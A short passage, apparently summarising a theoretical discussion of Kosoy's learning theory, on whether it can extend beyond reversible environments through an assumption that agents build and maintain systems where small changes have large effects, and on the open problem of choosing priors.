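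Small changes do not always dissipate in computers, where changing a single bit can alter everything a machine does afterwards. The critic argued that where small changes have large and predictable effects, some agent has usually built the system and keeps it working, so at least some agents can understand it. Kosoy thought this might extend the theory beyond reversible worlds, but was unsure whether the assumption was justified or how to formalise it. One version would require that an agent can work out the whole environment by studying the part where it can still undo its mistakes. That version allows a very broad range of priors, and Kosoy had no criterion for choosing among them.
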